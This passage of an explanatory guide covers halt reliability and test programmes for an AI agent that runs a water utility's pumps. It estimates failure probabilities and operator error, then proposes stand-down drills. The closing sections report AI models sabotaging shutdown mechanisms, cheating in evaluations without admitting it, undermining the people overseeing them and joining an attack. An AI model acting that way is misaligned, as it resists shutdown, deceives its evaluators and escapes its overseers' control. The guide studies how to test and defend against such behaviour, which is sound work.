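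0.8 × 0.0088 + 0.2 × 0.0876 ≈ 0.025

which is nearly three times worse. Running the same incomplete test every month would lower it only to about 0.018, because no number of repetitions finds a fault that the test can't detect.

Tests can also create exposure. If each test disables the halt channel for half an hour while the agent keeps running, monthly testing adds 0.5 / 730 ≈ 0.0007 to the average, roughly doubling it to 0.0014. Weekly testing would raise it to about 0.0031. The utility can avoid this by handing the pumps to the float controller before each test, except in tests of the halt itself.

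### A second channel and the failures it shares

The utility could install a second, identical set of switches, either of which can stop the pumps. Engineers use β (beta) for the share of hidden failures that disable both channels at once, such as a flood in the cabinet or a wiring mistake that a technician makes twice in one afternoon. A common approximation for the pair is

((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

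The first term covers separate failures. It has a 3 where the earlier formula had a 2 because the stop is lost only when both channels have failed. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show that a first failure stays hidden for half the interval on average, but when the second occurs, on average only a third of the interval remains. The other term covers shared failures. Two channels that fail together behave like one, so this term is the earlier formula multiplied by β.

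With yearly tests and 10% of failures shared, the two terms are 0.00008 and 0.00088, which add up to 0.00096. Shared failures, the second term, account for more than nine tenths of the remaining risk.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such results into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Level 1 covers average probabilities of failure from 0.1 down to 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, as the safety consultancy exida explains.

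| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00073 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test, no shared failures | 0.00010 | SIL 3 |
| Two channels, yearly test, 10% shared | 0.00096 | SIL 3, barely |
| Three channels, yearly test, 10% shared | 0.00088 | SIL 3 |

Adding a third identical channel would achieve almost nothing. Halving the shared failures to 5% would help much more, lowering the two-channel figure to about 0.00053. The utility could do this by using switches of different makes and having different people service them on different days.

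A result within a range isn't enough to meet the level, because the standard also sets requirements for design and software development. The calculation has to include everything from the sensor to the motor. These ranges apply only to functions needed no more than about once a year.

Monthly tests of one channel and yearly tests of two give similar protection, so the choice depends on cost. With one demand a year and a flood costing $200,000, moving from yearly to monthly tests reduces expected flood losses by about $1,600 a year. If each handover to the float controller costs $20, the eleven extra tests cost $220, well below that saving. If each test interrupted the town's supply and cost $2,000, the extra tests would cost $22,000, and the second channel would be the better purchase at any price below about $1,560 a year.

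### Adding the operator

All these figures assume that somebody orders the halt. If the operator fails to act in one demand in ten, the override works only when she acts and the equipment also works. With yearly tests of one channel, the chance of failure is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.0088) ≈ 0.108

| Equipment | Override fails if she misses 1 demand in 10 | Override fails if she misses 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
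| One channel, yearly test | 10.8% | 5.8% |
| One channel, monthly test | 10.1% | 5.1% |
| Two channels, yearly test | 10.1% | 5.1% |

Twelve times as much testing lowers the chance of failure by less than one percentage point, while halving the operator's failures lowers it by five. Organisations tend to start by buying better switches, perhaps because that is easier than changing what people do at three in the morning. When the operator's failures are counted, none of the arrangements in the first column reaches even level 1.

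An automatic trip can halt the system without the operator when a float can detect the fault. The trip still depends on the switches, so a welded contact would prevent both the trip and the operator from halting the system.

### Evidence from escalators

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and real rates vary widely. At Davis station near Boston in February 2026, riders passed a man trapped by an escalator for more than twenty minutes, though a stop button was beside them. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked by before someone called emergency services roughly 18 minutes after his fall. Transit staff took more than 22 minutes to reach him. Perez adds that two riders briefly pulled at him and then moved on, so at least some people saw that he needed help and still did not use the button.

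When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. WHDH (2026), a local television station, reported that the person ahead of her pressed it and that she injured her hand. Axios (2026) reported that she went to hospital. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that in June, passers-by used the emergency stop when a person's loose clothing caught in an escalator, and rescuers freed that person unhurt.

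The transit authority's campaign about stop buttons may have helped, but the situations also differed. The February accident happened before dawn, and riders passed on a parallel staircase. In July the person who pressed the button was on the escalator, just ahead of the victim. Perez also cites research on video recordings of public conflicts, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine cases out of ten, so the February response was probably unusual. The comparison is limited, though, because that research covered conflicts rather than accidents, and bystanders can help in a conflict without having to find a stop button.

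Unlike the riders, an operator has training and a duty to watch. But if she has never used the control, she shares one problem with them. People who want to help do the first thing they think of, and they think of pulling at a man's shirt before they think of a button they have never pressed.

### Evidence from aircraft landings

Even trained professionals can follow a clear rule less than one time in ten. An aircraft's approach is *unstable* when, for example, it is too fast or too high near the runway. Airline policies then require a *go-around*, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs and tries again. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 96% of approaches are stable and that only around 3% of the rest end in a go-around. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable,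 and crews would break off 12 of those 400.

To find out why, Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, used two worldwide online surveys, one of pilots and one of the managers who run the policies. Pilots did not think the criteria were realistic and were not very aware of the risk. Managers were mostly disengaged from the problem. The industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal.

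Human error alone does not explain the 3%. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and Blajev and Curtis concede that existing guidance may require go-arounds when the risk is very low. Crews also reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding a limit on the aircraft's performance. If that rate held with full compliance, about 40 of the 400 go-arounds would have such an outcome. A pilot who ignores the rule may be considering the real risks of a go-around, but often with a poor idea of the danger of continuing to land.

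Blajev and Curtis's conclusion that go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents also deserves some caution. Approach and landing account for about 65% of accidents, and a study of aircraft that ran off runways found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of those cases. The 54% is the product of these two figures, so the calculation appears to apply a result about runway excursions to all approach and landing accidents.

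Their advice applies well to other overrides. They give priority to automatic alerts, so that the pilot does not have to judge alone whether the approach has become unstable. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. The waterworks could do the same from its ordinary records, by listing every time the level passed the halt mark and checking whether anyone acted. Organisations usually investigate stops because they are visible and annoying, but nobody complains about a missed halt that happened to end well, and there may be many more of those.

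### Automation bias and takeover time

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Walter (2023) suggests it may explain why participants in an online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Perez notes that people also make the opposite mistake, overriding a machine that is right, and that their attention fades when they watch a process that rarely needs them. He describes sabotage exercises in which AI models undermined the people overseeing them. The models succeeded as much because the evaluators became more trusting and less attentive as because of their own skill.

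These experiments mostly test whether people can judge advice. An operator with a float gauge has an easier task, because she can see that the tank is nearly full without knowing why the agent started six pumps. The experiments apply more directly when her only evidence is the agent's own page.

Even an attentive person needs time to work out what is happening before she can take over. That time depends on the plant, its displays and the person, so the utility has to measure it in its own drills.

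### The objection that oversight gives false assurance

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty algorithms and by letting vendors and agencies shift the blame when something goes wrong. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US policy and needs much closer scrutiny.

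One reply is to demand evidence for each use. Walter would rely on human overseers only where someone has shown that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Green's own remedy goes further by requiring agencies first to justify using the algorithm at all and to support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then have to review and approve the justification.

Perez replies that stopping a system is a narrower task than supervising it and need not involve a person. A machine can stop itself and then call someone. This answers the objection where a sensor can detect the danger, as the float switch does at 900 cubic metres. It doesn't help with an agent that is buying the wrong chemicals, because somebody has to recognise that the purchases are wrong.

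Green's criticism is strongest when a policy names an operator to override the system but nobody has checked whether she can do it. It is much weaker against a utility that measures how often its operators halt the pumps in time, publishes the result and installs an automatic trip where they can't. If the utility finds that its human override doesn't work, it has to be willing to restrict the agent.

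### A test programme for the waterworks

The utility can test the whole chain without causing a flood by starting with the tank half full. At 500 cubic metres, six pumps would need 50 minutes to make it overflow, and a second employee can stand at the local button throughout the test.

| Test | What staff do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end halt under load | Run all six pumps, freeze the level on the agent's page and keep the network busy | The tank stops filling within 15 minutes of the first extra pump starting |
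| Lost link | Unplug the link to the control room while six pumps run | The float controller takes over within two minutes without a command, and keeps the pumps when the link returns |
| Absent key holder | Tell the operator on duty to put down her card and ignore the telephone | Another key holder, or someone at the local button, halts the pumps within the same 15 minutes |
| Agent with helpers | Halt the agent while three helpers are working and a harmless scheduled job is waiting | No service records any further action by any of them, and the job does not run |
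| Restart | Reset the button, then send a resume command with two signatures, then with three | Nothing restarts until the third signature, and the agent repeats no earlier order |

The 15-minute limit leaves a five-minute margin in the 20-minute time budget. The network should be busy during the test because some faults appear only under load, as Knight Capital found when its monitoring tool fell behind in heavy trading. The operator shouldn't know which night the test will take place. If she does, the test will measure how quickly she presses a button but leave out the slower step of noticing a fault.

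The two-minute limit for the lost-link test assumes that the lease lasts one minute and the pumps take another minute to stop. Before ending the test, staff should plug the cable back in to see what happens when contact returns. If the agent immediately regains control of the pumps, the plant has failed the test, even if the pumps stopped correctly.

In the test with an absent key holder, staff should also try a revoked card at every cabinet. A cabinet that did not receive the revocation will still accept the card, and without this test the fault would go unnoticed until a thief used a lost card.

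In the test with helpers, staff have to keep watching until the longest-lived access token has expired, because tokens can keep working after a halt. They also have to watch past the scheduled job's starting time. One of the helpers belongs to the pump manufacturer, so the manufacturer's night staff have to take part. If nobody there answers the telephone, the test fails.

### What to record and what counts as a pass

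For every test, staff should record when the fault began, when the operator noticed it, when she sent the halt, when the cabinet accepted it, when the switches opened and when the water stopped rising. The times after her decision should come from the cabinet and the separate meters. If a test takes 17 minutes, staff can use these records to tell whether the utility needs a better alarm or a faster link.

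Technicians should also write down the equipment's condition before they clean or adjust it. If someone frees a sticking switch and then records a successful test, the utility will underestimate λ and may decide to test less often.

Staff need to set the limits beforehand and apply them to each test separately, because an average can hide a dangerously slow halt. If nine halts take 10 minutes each and one takes 24, the average is 11.4 minutes, well within the budget, but the 24-minute halt would have put water in the street. A test also fails if the employee standing at the local button has to step in.

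Passing a few drills is weak evidence that an operator is reliable. An operator who misses one demand in ten has a 28% chance of passing twelve monthly drills in a row (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). To show with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one demand in ten, the utility would need 29 consecutive passes, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That would take almost two and a half years of monthly drills, and the result would reflect the performance of the team on the rota more than that of any one member.

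Drills can't establish the equipment's reliability in the same way, because showing a failure probability below 0.0088 would take about 340 tests with no failures. Engineers therefore estimate that probability from failure records for many similar parts, and use the utility's own tests to find and repair faults.

### How false halts wear down the response

Drills can also change how seriously people take an alarm. Suppose the panel gives one false alarm every 55 days, about 6.6 a year, and a real fault occurs once in two years. Then only about one alarm in 14 is real. An operator who learns this from experience may delay checking the tank, and the delay will usually be harmless.

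Twelve unannounced drills a year would raise the share of alarms that call for action to about 65%. This works only if the operator can't tell a drill from a fault and has to respond fully to both. If the utility lets her assume that an alarm is probably a drill, she will have more reason to wait before responding.

False halts do more damage than false alarms because other people bear the consequences. After a few needless stops, a manager may ask the operator to call before halting the system, or someone may disconnect a sensitive sensor and forget to reconnect it. The override then looks more reliable because the false halts have ended. Staff should record and fix the cause of every false halt, and treat a sensor as a hidden failure as soon as it is disconnected.

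If false halts remain frequent after that, the limit itself may be wrong. The pilots' experience suggests that people stop obeying a criterion they consider unrealistic, even when it is right. A utility that raises a trip from 850 to 900 cubic metres loses five minutes of margin with six pumps running. That may be worthwhile if operators act on the alarm again, which the drills can test.

### Stand-down drills for AI agents

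Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. Until an agent passes, it should have no access to the organisation's systems. The article aims the proposal especially at national security and critical infrastructure, and argues that a defence buyer can ask whether today's agents stop under pressure without settling the debate about future AI.

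The drill has to cover agents working as a team, mainly because of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, but about 700 of them joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what they would do together.

The article refers to being sure that agents will "obey" an order to stop, but its test is better than that word suggests, because an agent that has lost its access has stopped whether or not it obeyed. As with any halt, the organisation should judge the result from the records of the services the agents use.

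Staff should give the order while the agents are in the middle of a task, because unfinished work provoked resistance in experiments. Perez reports a study of more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown only about 16% of the time. The first study used models from 2025, and neither figure can be used to predict how a particular agent will behave at a particular plant. An agent may also behave differently when its inputs suggest that it is being tested. Perez cites an AISI finding from July 2026 that every frontier model it tested attempted to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it.

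A drill can miss an agent that nobody knows about. To test for this, the organisation can start a harmless extra agent beforehand, leave it off the official list, and see whether the responders find it or its permission expires on its own. If the agent is still running an hour later, the organisation can't rely on its list to end a real incident.

The result applies only to the setup that staff tested. A new model, another tool or a longer-lived password can invalidate it, so the utility should repeat the drill after every such change as well as on a fixed schedule. If the supplier replaces a hosted model without notice, the utility won't know to repeat the drill, which is a reason to require notice in the contract.
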